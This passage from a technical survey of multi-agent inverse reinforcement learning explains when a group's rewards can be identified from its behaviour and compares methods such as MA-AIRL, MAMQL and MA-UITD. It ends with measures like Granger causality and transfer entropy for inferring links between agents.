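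They use the Stag Hunt to show how weak this condition is. In this game, two hunters each choose stag or hare, and both choosing the same animal is an equilibrium. If the observer sees both hunt stag, the feasible set includes games very different from the original. In one, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In another, two hare hunters lose 10 each, while a lone hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter loses 1. This creates new equilibria in which the hunters choose different animals. An observer who used these rewards to predict the hunters' behaviour elsewhere could predict an equilibrium that the real game doesn't have.

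As one remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the rewards to fit every equilibrium of the original game. But the observer would have to know all the equilibria, and they acknowledge that computing even one is intractable in general. In the A/B game, the requirement would still not rank (A,A) against (B,B).

### What randomness restores

Their other remedy is entropy regularisation, which gives each agent the bonus for randomising described earlier, weighted by its temperature. The resulting equilibrium is called a quantal response equilibrium. In it, the agents' action frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium mostly reveals only which is better. If agent 1 plays A with probability p and agent 2 plays A with probability q, then in the A/B game

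λ log(p/(1 − p)) = q·[R_1(A,A) − R_1(B,A)] + (1 − q)·[R_1(A,B) − R_1(B,B)]

Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to a Stag Hunt in which one hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. They assume the observer knows that the game is symmetric and knows both hunters' temperatures, which differ. This gives two equations with two unknowns. Solving them shows that a hunter who chooses hare instead of stag loses 3 if the other hunts stag and gains about 1 if the other hunts hare, which rules out both distorted games above. Without symmetry, the observer would have only one equation for each hunter's two unknowns.

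They also state that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, so the observer need not work out which one the group is in. This is true only if the agents are random enough. In the A/B game, a temperature of 1 leaves a single equilibrium, in which each agent plays A about 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, there is one equilibrium in which both play A about 99% of the time and another in which both almost always play B. If the observer sees the 99% equilibrium, each agent faces B so rarely that the reward for (B,B) hardly affects the frequencies. A value of 20 for (B,B) would fit them just as well as the true value of 2 if an agent lost 1.14 instead of 1 by switching alone from (A,A).

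How much data would an observer need? For agents that don't randomise, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the following number of samples is enough, ignoring constants and logarithms:

γ² · R_max² · S · (|A_1| · |A_2| · … · |A_n|) / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

R_max is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states, and |A_i| is the number of actions available to agent i. The tolerance ε is the most any agent could gain in the true game by deviating from the policies the observer derives from the recovered rewards. Halving ε requires four times as many samples. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires about 12,000 times as many, because rewards far in the future then matter much more to the agents. The product in brackets is the number of joint actions, which is nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each. For two agents that randomise, the formula is also divided by the fourth power of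 the smallest probability that either agent gives to any action. If that probability is 1%, the number of samples rises by a factor of 100 million. Both results assume that the observer can sample any state and joint action, which isn't possible with a fixed record.

If agents play an exact equilibrium, no amount of data may be enough to learn the feasible set, meaning all the payoffs consistent with their strategies. If an agent always plays A, then A is at least as good as B and possibly much better. But if it plays B even once in a million rounds, A and B must be exactly equal, since otherwise it would never play the worse one. The feasible sets in these two cases are very different, but the records look identical until B appears. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that, for this reason, an observer of a two-player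 one-shot game can't in general learn the feasible set from samples.

The observer can learn it if every action the players use has some known minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, for instance, it takes about 300 rounds to be 95% sure of seeing a given action. The observer can also assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α by deviating. Barbara and colleagues show that the data needed then grows in proportion to 1/α, so assuming a smaller α requires more data. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for the feasible set in Markov games whose players randomise.

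### Preferences or mistakes

All of these results assume the observer knows how the agents turn rewards into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this assumption fails. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who believes people make only random mistakes can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

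Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine an agent's reward function. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner includes all of the agent's biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward, even after seeing the agent's complete policy.

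Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward, and they find that it doesn't help. These explanations are all about as short as any explanation can be:

- the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy;
- the agent wants to do whatever its policy prescribes, and always does what it wants;
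- the agent wants to avoid doing whatever its policy prescribes, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length that fits the same behaviour. An agent that competently pursues R behaves just like one that wants −R but consistently acts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the three above, because it must specify which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about rewards or rationality that don't come from the observations.

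The claim about length is the weakest part of the argument. An accurate account of someone's preferences and biases could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, if those preferences and biases produce it. The reasoning behind the claim would also suggest that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, which many people would reject. The mirror-image argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the sensible explanation being long. An observer can exclude the mirror image by assuming that agents usually do better than chance, but that assumption is normative.

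The differences between these explanations matter if the observer wants to help the agent, or to know what it would do if it made fewer mistakes. All the explanations predict the same policy, so any of them is enough to predict the agent under the same conditions.

Shah and colleagues used simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence to test whether an observer could learn an agent's planner from data. In one version, the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, trains a neural network to imitate how the agent plans in them, and then uses it to infer the rewards for other tasks. In another, the observer learns the planner and the rewards together, assuming that the agent is close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but this benefit was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact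 planning calculation with a neural network.

In a group, the solution concept is part of the planner. Two agents playing (A,A) might be a team that prefers A and coordinates well, or a team that prefers B but coordinates poorly and is stuck on A. The observer needs to know how well the group coordinates before inferring what it wants.

### What narrows the feasible set

Observing the same agent under different conditions helps distinguish objectives that fit the same behaviour. Suppose the door between the two rooms now has a toll of 5. At γ = 0.9, going in is worth 4 after the toll, both to an agent that gets 1 for each step in the right room and to an agent that gets 9 for entering. If γ falls to 0.5, the second agent still goes in, but the first stays out because the room is now worth only 1 to it, which is less than the toll.

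Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover a single agent's reward up to a constant, if the agent randomises at a known temperature. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that an observer can run beforehand. For one environment and two discount factors, the observer subtracts each action's table of transition probabilities from the first action's table and stacks the results. The reward is recoverable if and only if the rank of the stacked table is one less than the number of states, as it is for the two rooms.

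The test fails if the state includes anything that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather, because an agent that can't affect the weather can't show whether it likes rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough in this case.

These results only partly carry over to groups. Freihaut and Ramponi show that with two agents, single-agent theory recovers only agent 1's reward for each of its own actions, averaged over agent 2's actions. If each agent has five actions, agent 1 has 25 rewards in each state, but its policy provides only four independent numbers. Freihaut and Ramponi find that the rewards become identifiable up to a constant in zero-sum games where each reward is the sum of one term for agent 1's action and another for agent 2's. This is a strong assumption because in a one-shot game of this kind, neither agent's best action depends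 on what the other does.

Varying the conditions helps with a group if it changes how often each agent plays each action. In the A/B game, an observer who knows the temperatures and sees how agent 1 responds when agent 2 plays A at two different frequencies can solve the earlier equation for both reward differences. Switching from A to B lowers agent 1's reward by 1 if agent 2 plays A and raises it by 2 if agent 2 plays B. These differences don't rank (A,A) against (B,B) unless the observer also knows that the agents have a common reward. In that case, agent 1's choices show that (A,A) is 1 better than (B,A), and agent 2's choices show that (B,B) is 2 better than (B,A), so (B,B) is 1 better than (A,A).

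Several imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/m. Here α is the share of its time that the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs no earlier demonstrator visited, and m is the number of pairs the earlier demonstrators visited. For example, if m is 50 and α is 20%, the limit must be below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards for all pairs add up to 1.

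Kim and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. For this to work, every seriously wrong reward must make some demonstrator look worse than the limit assumed for that demonstrator. The limits must also be correct, since one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

Their proofs are for one agent, but they also apply to a team with a common reward if the observer treats the team as a single agent choosing joint actions. In the A/B game, an observer who allows the team to fall short by up to 1 per round can conclude only that (B,B) is at most 1 better than (A,A), not that (A,A) is at least as good as (B,B). When agents have separate rewards, the observer can still combine the constraints from several groups, but Nash conditions never compare outcomes that differ in more than one agent's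 action.

If the feasible set is still large, the observer may not need to choose one reward from it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. They use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the decision. An observer who sees (A,A) can predict that neither agent would gain by switching alone. But if the observer has to remove one of the two options, and otherwise knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, either choice could lower each agent's reward by 1, the largest possible loss.

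## Estimating rewards from a group's trajectories

Even when the feasible set is large, an observer can estimate a reward by adding assumptions that pick out one member of the set. Practical methods assume a solution concept, a form for the reward, and usually a preference for small or simple rewards. Most fit a separate reward function for each agent, so an observer who wants a collective objective must check whether these rewards agree. Factorised inverse soft Q-learning, a method for teams, instead assumes a common reward.

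### Adversarial estimation

The maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi drivers requires the constant Z, a sum over every possible path. An observer can compute this sum on a road map, but not for several agents moving through continuous space. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced a method called MA-AIRL, which avoids the sum by training neural networks against each other.

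Its solution concept is an equilibrium of noisy best responses. In a one-shot game, this is defined by a process in which agents take turns choosing a new action, with probability proportional to exp(the agent's own reward) given the others' current actions. The equilibrium is the set of frequencies to which the joint actions converge over many turns. In a Markov game, expected return replaces reward, and the equilibrium is computed backwards from the last step.

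In the earlier A/B game, where each agent gets a reward of 1 for matching on A and 2 for matching on B, agents in this equilibrium play (A,A) 22% of the time and (B,B) 61%, and mismatch the other 17%. In a quantal response equilibrium at a temperature of 1, the agents randomise independently and mismatch about 32% of the time. The new assumption makes the record more informative because the observer sees how agent 1 responds to each of agent 2's two actions, which gives two equations for agent 1's reward instead of one. However, agents that choose simultaneously can't respond to each other's current actions, so the assumption is false for them unless something else coordinates their choices.

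To fit the rewards, the observer would like to maximise the probability of the recorded joint actions, but there is usually no formula for the long-run frequencies. Yu and colleagues replace that probability with a pseudolikelihood, the product over agents of

probability of agent i's action, given the state and the other agents' actions

For (A,A), this product is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53, well above the 22% of the time that the agents actually play it. But Yu and colleagues prove that, given enough data from agents in this equilibrium, maximising the product leads to the same rewards as maximising the true probability.

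Each of these conditional probabilities still has a Z of its own, and this is where the adversarial training comes in. Every agent has a policy network q, which tries to imitate the expert, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the expert's moves from the imitator's. The discriminator estimates the chance that a move came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

where f is a learned score for the move and q is the imitator's probability of making it. If exp(f) is 0.3 and q is 0.1, then D is 0.75, so the imitator should make this move more often. Training alternates between improving f and improving q. When the imitator matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and exp(f) equals the expert's own probability of the move. At that point f measures how good a move is compared with the alternatives, which isn't yet a reward. Yu and colleagues therefore write f as a reward estimate g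 plus a separately learned shaping term, which can absorb the shaping and leave g closer to the true reward.

MA-AIRL was tested on a simulated task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The baseline was MA-GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates behaviour without separating out a reward. MA-AIRL's agents averaged a return of −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random play. In a competitive task with two agents, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

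The algorithm had no information about which tasks were cooperative. In the cooperative ones, the rewards it learned for different agents were highly correlated, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that it can find a common reward. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because selfish players' choices in a potential game, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, also fit a common reward.

### Inverse Q-learning

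Adversarial training can be unstable, since each network's target changes whenever the other improves. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the discriminator. Its method, MAMQL, learns how valuable each action is and recovers the reward from those values.

For each agent i, it learns a value Q̄_i(s,a_i), which is the expected return from action a_i in state s, averaged over what the other agents might do. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q̄_i). The average immediate reward then follows by subtraction:

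R̄_i(s,a_i) = Q̄_i(s,a_i) − γ · expected value of the next state

If an action is worth 10 and leads to a state worth 10, then at γ = 0.9 its reward must be 1. Training adjusts Q̄_i to raise the implied rewards of the demonstrated moves while lowering the value of the starting states, so that the demonstrated moves get higher values than the alternatives. A second network then learns a full reward function whose average over the other agents' actions must equal R̄_i.

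That last step leaves many possible values for the rewards. One of the tests puts four cars at a crossroads, each of which can slow down, speed up or keep going. In every state there are 81 joint actions, so each car has 81 rewards but only three averages to determine them. Freihaut and Ramponi identified this same averaging as the limit of single-agent theory.

The cars earn 2 for reaching their destination and −4 for a collision. The expert's average return was 1.72, compared with 1.71 for MAMQL, 0.31 for a simpler multi-agent version of the same idea, and −1.62 for MA-AIRL. Haynam and colleagues describe their largest dataset as 70,000 steps in one passage and 70,000 episodes in another, so the amount of data is unclear. In a cooking game where two agents have to deliver soup together, MAMQL scored only 13.2 against the expert's 24.3, but MA-AIRL and plain copying of the expert's actions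 both scored almost nothing.

### One reward for the whole team

If the observer knows the agents are a team, it could treat them as a single agent and apply inverse Q-learning to their joint actions. But a large team has too many joint actions for this, and each agent may see only part of the state. Treating each agent separately avoids both problems but ignores how the agents depend on one another.

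Bui, Mai and Nguyen take an intermediate approach in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*. Each agent has a local value Q_i that depends only on its own observation and action. One "mixing" network combines these local values into a value for the team's joint action, and another combines the agents' state values into a value for the team's state. The weights in both networks can change with the global state but can't be negative. As in the single-agent case, the common reward is the team's action value minus the discounted team value of the next state.

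For this to work, the best joint policy must consist of the policies that are best for each agent locally. Bui and colleagues call this individual-global consistency and prove that it holds. An agent's state value is its expected Q_i plus a bonus for randomising, and the policy that maximises it picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_i), whatever the other agents do. Because the mixing weights are never negative, raising any agent's state value can't lower the team's. So if every agent maximises its own value, the team's value is also at its maximum. Bui and colleagues also prove that, for given mixing weights, the training objective has a single peak as a function of the local values, so the method doesn't need adversarial training.

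Consistency restricts which team rewards the method can represent. In the one-shot A/B game, agent 1 should choose A if agent 2 chooses A, and B if agent 2 chooses B. But with agent 2's action fixed, the team's value cannot fall as agent 1's local value rises. The action with the higher local value must therefore be at least as good for the team whichever action agent 2 chooses, so no factorised value can represent a reward for matching. The agents can avoid this limit only if they observe something beforehand that indicates which action to match on.

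Bui and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft battles, using up to 4,096 expert trajectories. With ten agents on each side playing the Protoss faction, the expert team won 90% of battles and the team trained with the factorised method won 77%. A version that simply adds up the local values won 38%, MA-GAIL 28% and MA-AIRL 20%. On an easier task where three agents spread out over landmarks, the factorised method did worse than plain copying, with a return of −24.2 against −20.5. The expert's return was −11.1. These experiments measure how well the agents perform and don't test whether the recovered reward is correct.

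The baselines' scores also depend on who runs them. In Yu and colleagues' own experiments, MA-AIRL had a return of −12.73 and the expert −12.71 on a task in which one agent tells another where to go. When Bui and colleagues ran MA-AIRL on a task of the same kind, its return was −125.5 and their expert's was −19.4.

### Fitting an equilibrium to noisy observations

The methods so far use hundreds or thousands of clean demonstrations. An observer at a real junction might have only one recording, with noisy positions and no direct measurement of speed. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) designed a method for this situation in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*. They assume the observer knows the dynamics and the general form of each driver's costs, and only has to find the weights.

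In the main example, two cars have to swap sides without colliding. Each driver's cost is a weighted sum of five terms: distance from the goal near the end of the trajectory, closeness to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. The weights differ between drivers, and each driver's weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the cost. Each driver commits to a whole sequence of controls, and the two sequences form a Nash equilibrium.

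If a driver's controls minimize a smooth cost, a small change in them leaves the driver's total cost unchanged to first order, including the effects on later positions. This condition gives equations that link the weights to the trajectory. For example, suppose a driver chooses a position x between a goal at 10 and a companion at y, with cost w(x − 10)² + (1 − w)(x − y)². Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 10w + (1 − w)y. If x is 7 and y is 4, then w is 0.5. If noise changes the measured y to 5, the estimate of w drops to 0.4.

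The baseline deals with noise by smoothing the trajectory first, then choosing the weights that come closest to satisfying the equations. Its weakness is that the smoothing doesn't take into account what the drivers might want. Peters and colleagues instead estimate the trajectory and the weights together. Among all the combinations that satisfy the equations exactly, they look for the one that makes the observations most probable. They use the smoothed trajectory only as a starting point. The search can still end at a poor local solution, and the result may not be an equilibrium, because the equations are necessary conditions but not sufficient ones.

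They simulated 880 recordings of the two cars, each 25 seconds long, at 22 noise levels, and estimated the weights from each recording separately. With noisy measurements of the full state, in 104 cases the baseline produced weights for which they couldn't solve the game. When they also hid the cars' speeds, the number rose to 218. The joint method had no such failures and predicted the cars' positions more accurately. The joint method recovers individual objectives, but only as combinations of terms the observer has already thought of.

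### Modelling what the agents expect of each other

An equilibrium requires each agent to anticipate the others correctly, which strangers working together for the first time may not be able to do. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) therefore estimates what each agent could have believed about its teammate and uses those beliefs to infer that agent's reward.

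Their method, MIRL-ToM, starts with a list of reward profiles, such as "focuses on the task" and "focuses on helping". At each step, it updates the probability of every profile by Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the observed action under that profile

If two profiles are equally likely, and the teammate takes an action that has a 60% chance under one and 20% under the other, the first profile's probability rises to 75%. The method then applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to each agent separately. For each candidate reward, it simulates the agent planning around a teammate who is expected to act as these changing beliefs predict, and it adjusts the reward until the simulated behaviour matches the recorded behaviour.

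The test was a simulated rescue with two agents, a medic and an explorer, recorded in 16 runs of 25 steps. There was no outside baseline, but Wu and colleagues varied the list of profiles. The medic's true reward gave evacuating victims a weight of 0.63 and waiting a weight of 0.03. With a list that left out the true rewards, the method recovered weights of 0.28 and 0.26, greatly overestimating the medic's reward for waiting. When the method was given the explorer's true reward, it still recovered 0.25 and 0.27, so the error in this case can't come from wrong beliefs about the teammate. When each agent had to believe that its teammate wanted the opposite of its true goals, the weights never converged.

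*MA-UITD* (October 2026) treats beliefs more simply, in a way that scales to continuous movement. It assumes that each agent expects the others to behave as they did in the recorded data. The observer can then use that data to average over the others' actions, without a simulator or a model of the dynamics.

The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state that the agents arrive in. All agents share the features Φ, which a neural network learns, but each agent has its own weights w_i. For every action, the method predicts the discounted total of each feature that will follow. This list of totals, ψ_i, should satisfy

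ψ_i(now) = average of [Φ(next state) + γ · ψ_i(next step)]

and the value of the action is w_i · ψ_i. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the weights and the predicted totals so that recorded actions score higher than alternatives, and the other makes the features and the totals fit the equation above. The result is an explicit reward, w_i · Φ(s), for each agent.

In a task where two agents have to cover two landmarks, MA-UITD's agents had a return of −21.8, close to the expert's −21.6. MA-AIRL's agents had a return of −22.1 and MAMQL's had −28.1. The reward that MA-UITD recovered had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for MA-AIRL and −0.14 for MAMQL. The datasets for this and the other simulated tasks had 500 to 4,000 episodes. All the methods received the distances between agents and landmarks as inputs, which makes a reward for covering landmarks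 much easier to find.

In five pairs of mice, the same method estimated that followers valued being near their partner more than leaders did (p = 0.026). The mice had to reach the same zone together to be rewarded, so a follower that cared only about the reward would also have had a reason to stay close. The fitted reward function adds separate terms for each mouse's position and for the distance between the two mice. It has no term for both mice being in the zone at once, so the distance term may partly reflect the value of being there together.

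### Simulated swimmers

Nobody knows the true reward of a real animal. Simulations avoid this problem, and *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023) simulates both single robots with a known objective and a school of artificial fish with a known rule of motion.

The method alternates between training a policy on the current reward estimate and improving that estimate. It approximates Z from sampled trajectories and corrects for the policies producing some trajectories more often than others. The policy gets more than a thousand updates for each update of the reward, which gives it time to adapt.

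The robots were a swimmer, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Each robot's true reward was the distance it covered in 1,000 steps, minus a penalty for strong joint movements. Wälchli and colleagues trained an expert on this reward, recorded 100 of its runs, and then applied their method without giving it the reward. The policies it learned reached 95% of the expert's maximum return for the swimmer and the hopper, but only 65% for the walker, which has more joints to control.

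The school had 25 swimmers moving in three dimensions at constant speed. They followed an established model of schooling, which computes each swimmer's target direction. Wälchli and colleagues described the school by how strongly it rotated and how well the swimmers' directions were aligned, and they report that the learned reward reproduces the collective behaviour. Because the swimmers followed a known rule of motion rather than a reward, an observer can check how the school moves but has no true reward to compare with the recovered one.

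The swimmers' rewards differ only because each swimmer applies the same reward function to its own state, so one can receive a high reward while another receives a low one. The policy maximises the average of the swimmers' returns. The method therefore assumes that the school cooperates, so its success isn't evidence that the fish cooperate.

### Three tests of a recovered reward

A recovered reward can be right in three ways:

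- it agrees with the true reward;
- agents that optimise it in the original environment behave like the ones in the record;
- agents that optimise it in a changed environment do well by the true reward.

In a group, a new teammate also counts as a changed environment.

Results from *MA-UITD* show how much the first two can differ. In Simple Push, a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary blocks it, and the expert's return for the good agent was −7.23. In Gems, two agents can collect small gems alone or a valuable one together, and the expert's return was 3.58.

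| Method | Return, good agent | Correlation with true reward | Return, Gems | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | −7.89 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −7.44 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | −7.32 | 0.85 | 2.95 | 0.71 |

MAMQL's agents performed much more like the experts than MA-AIRL's did, although MAMQL's rewards agreed less with the true ones. In Gems, half of the gems the experts collected were the valuable shared kind, compared with 51% for MAMQL's agents. MA-AIRL's agents never collected any of these.

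Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. In the earlier two-room example, a reward of 1 for each step in the right room gives the agent 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, while the equivalent shaped reward of 9 for entering gives it 9, 0, 0, 0. The two sequences have a correlation of −1. MA-UITD considers only rewards for the state an agent arrives in, which allows little shaping, but MAMQL's rewards can also depend on the current state. Squared error can also mislead. Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL's average squared error is 3 to 300 times lower than that of the methods it was compared with, but when most steps have zero reward, an estimate of zero everywhere also has a small squared error.

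Shaping can't explain the error in the explorer's recovered reward in the rescue task, because the true reward was a fixed combination of three terms. The true weights were 0.50 for evacuating victims, 0.25 for searching and 0.25 for staying near a medic who calls for help. In one condition, Wu and colleagues recovered weights of 0.17, 0.21 and 0.62, which rank the most important goal last. Yet behaviour simulated with the recovered weights differed from the record by 2.13 on their scale, while a fresh simulation with the true weights differed by 2.25, so comparing behaviour did not reveal the error.

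Better imitation can even remove information about the reward. In the landmark task, Yu and colleagues found that MA-GAIL's reward signal was highly correlated with the true reward early in training and much less so later. As the imitator approaches the expert, MA-GAIL's discriminator gives every move a probability of one half, and a constant signal carries no information about the expert's reward.

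An estimated reward can also correlate well with the true reward but lead to worse behaviour than the expert's. In a version of Simple Push with continuous movement, MA-UITD's reward for the good agent had a correlation of 0.72 with the true reward, but the agent's return was −8.6 compared with the expert's −6.7. Similarly, in Peters and colleagues' simulation of a highway with five cars, hiding the cars' speeds hardly changed the baseline's error in the weights but made its predictions of the cars' positions much worse, because some weights affect the motion far more than others.

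None of these experiments optimises a recovered reward again in a changed environment. The StarCraft battles vary, but the agents use policies they have already learned. Imitation is weak evidence that a reward would pass this third test. Suppose an observer of the two rooms infers a reward of 1 for pressing "cross" on the left or "stay" on the right, and 0 for anything else. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But if the effects of the two buttons are then swapped, an agent with this reward keeps pressing "cross" and remains in the left room forever. An agent with the shaped reward presses the other button and moves to the right room, despite the correlation of −1.

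Even without a change of environment, a policy can maximise the learned reward and still perform worse than the expert. Wälchli and colleagues capped the learned reward at 0.5 per step, or 500 over a run. The walker's policy reached that cap but earned only 65% of the true reward that the expert did.

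## What counts as a link between agents

The methods above estimate what each agent wants, but not which agents affect which others. An observer has to decide what "affect" means before drawing an interaction graph, because the word has at least four senses and the same group can have a different graph under each.

### Four kinds of link

In physical coupling, one agent's action moves or blocks another by force. Suppose two robots on a raft are photographing the sky, out of each other's sight, and exchange no messages. When robot 1 walks, the raft tilts and robot 2 slides. Robot 2's reward stays the same because it earns a point per photograph and can take one equally well from any spot.

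Agents can be linked by perception, when one responds to what it senses of another. For example, a pedestrian notices a stranger across the street looking up at a roof, and looks up too. The stranger didn't touch the pedestrian or mean to tell him anything, and whatever is on the roof doesn't depend on the stranger.

Message passing requires a sender to produce a signal for a receiver. If a weather station radios a forecast to a ship beyond the horizon and the ship changes course, the station has affected the ship without touching it or coming into view. The ship's reward depends on the weather and its own course, not on what the station does.

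Payoff dependence means that agent i's reward depends on agent j's action even when i's own action stays the same. Two players of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms are linked only in this way. The link may not affect behaviour. Selfish players always defect, so forcing one player to cooperate would not change what the other does. Researchers who study network games look for payoff links by other methods.

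Some movements are both perceived by a partner and meant as a message. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates two agents in a maze who must both press the same button, red or blue, but only the leader knows which. The leader's shortest route to either button takes three steps, and the first two are the same for both colours, so its partner learns the colour only at the last step. A route around the edge takes five steps but reveals the colour at the first. The leader takes a longer route of this kind to help its partner. The link is perceptual because the partner only watches, but the leader chose its path to inform the partner. An observer could test for this by blocking the partner's view. The detour was a message if the leader then goes back to the short route.

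### Four measures of influence

An observer who has only a joint trajectory must infer links from how well one agent's past predicts another's future. The simplest measure is lagged correlation. Let v_i(t) be an arrow of length 1 in agent i's direction of travel at time t. Then

C_ij(τ) = average over t of v_i(t) · v_j(t + τ)

The product is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If C_ij is highest at τ = 0.4 seconds, j tends to travel in the direction that i took 0.4 seconds earlier, which suggests that i leads.

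Lagged correlation ignores what j would have done anyway. Two agents that each alternate left, right, left, right will predict each other perfectly, even on different continents. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, deals with this by comparing two predictions of j's next move:

G(i→j) = ln(error variance using j's past / error variance using j's past and i's past)

If i's past adds nothing, the two errors are equal and G is zero, as it is for the alternating agents.

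In its usual form, Granger causality relies on linear prediction. Suppose j stops whenever i swerves, whether to the left or to the right. Left and right swerves cancel out in a linear formula, so G can be zero although j responds every time. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced, compares whole probability distributions instead:

T(i→j) = average of log₂[ P(j's next move | j's past, i's past) / P(j's next move | j's past) ]

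One measure of a link from agent i to agent j is the number of bits by which i's past reduces uncertainty about j's next move. This measure detects dependence of any form.

Transfer entropy still can't distinguish direct links from indirect ones. If agent 1 influences agent 2, who influences agent 3, then T(1→3) is usually positive. As James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain, Sun and Bollt proposed causation entropy for this reason. It adds the past of a third agent k to both predictions:

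C(i→j | k) = average of log₂[ P(j's next move | pasts of j, k and i) / P(j's next move | pasts of j and k) ]

In the chain, C(1→3 | 2) is zero. With more agents, k can stand for all the others, but the amount of data needed soon becomes impractically large. Ten agents with five actions each have about 95 trillion possible histories over two steps.

All four measures quantify prediction. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) calls transfer entropy a measure of conditional correlation rather than direct effect, and one of Schreiber's simulations illustrates the difference. He linked 100 units in a ring, each driven by the one before it. At one coupling strength, the units settled into a repeating two-step pattern. The transfer entropy between neighbours then fell to zero, even though they were still coupled, because each unit's own past already predicted its next state.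 A group that coordinates very smoothly may therefore appear to have no links until something disturbs it.

### Two robots and a beacon

Two robots drive towards the same beacon, which jumps to the left or right at random every second. Robot 1 turns towards where the beacon was one second ago. Robot 2 has a slower camera and turns towards where the beacon was two seconds ago. Each robot turns the wrong way 10% of the time, and neither can detect the other.

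Robot 2's turn matches robot 1's previous turn when both are correct or both are incorrect, which happens 82% of the time. The measures below use −1 for left and +1 for right.

| Measure | Robot 1 → robot 2 | Robot 2 → robot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged correlation, one second | 0.64 | 0 |
| Granger causality | 0.53 | 0 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Causation entropy, given the beacon | 0 bits | 0 bits |

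Every pairwise measure indicates that robot 1 leads and robot 2 follows. More data won't correct this, because the pair would produce exactly the same statistics if robot 2 ignored the beacon and copied robot 1's last turn 82% of the time.

The beacon is a common driver, an outside cause that makes agents look linked when they aren't. Schreiber notes that an observer can remove the influence of a known common driver by conditioning on it, and here the causation entropy is correctly zero. But to tell copying from the beacon's influence, the observer must have recorded the beacon, and robot 1 must make some mistakes. If robot 1 never made mistakes, its turns would carry no information beyond the beacon's history. Causation entropy would then be zero even if robot 2 were copying robot 1.

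An observer with no record of the beacon can still test whether robot 2 is copying robot 1 by tossing a coin every second and forcing robot 1 to turn accordingly. Robot 2 will match about 25 of 50 forced turns if it is watching the beacon and about 41 if it is copying robot 1. This test shows whether robot 1 influences robot 2 but not how, since a hidden tow rope or a radio signal could also produce matches. To find out how, the observer has to cover robot 2's camera or jam its radio and repeat the test.

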